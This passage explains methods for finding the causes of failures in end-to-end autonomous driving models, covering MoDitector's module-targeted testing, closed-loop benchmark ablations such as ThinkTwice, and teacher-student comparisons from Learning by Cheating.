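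*MoDitector*, a testing method for driving systems, makes the same complaint about tests that look only for collisions or near misses, and proposes searching for scenarios that make a chosen module fail. If a system's modules pass tracks and forecasts to each other, a tester can check each module's output against the truth. If they pass queries, the tester can do this only where the model also produces readable output, such as UniAD's forecasts. Even then, a wrong forecast may not have contributed to the crash.

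Researchers can learn more about causes from closed-loop benchmarks when they change one part of a model and run the same routes again. Guan and colleagues cite ThinkTwice, which showed that the capacity of the planning part can limit how well an end-to-end model drives. Researchers can also compare the two models in Learning by Cheating, which gives a "teacher" model the exact state of the simulated scene and trains a "student" to imitate the teacher from camera images. If the student crashes at a junction and the teacher doesn't, the cause is probably the student's camera input or how well it learned to imitate. If both crash, better perception alone probably wouldn't have prevented the crash. The comparison can't separate forecasting from planning unless the teacher has a forecasting part whose output researchers can replace with the true future.
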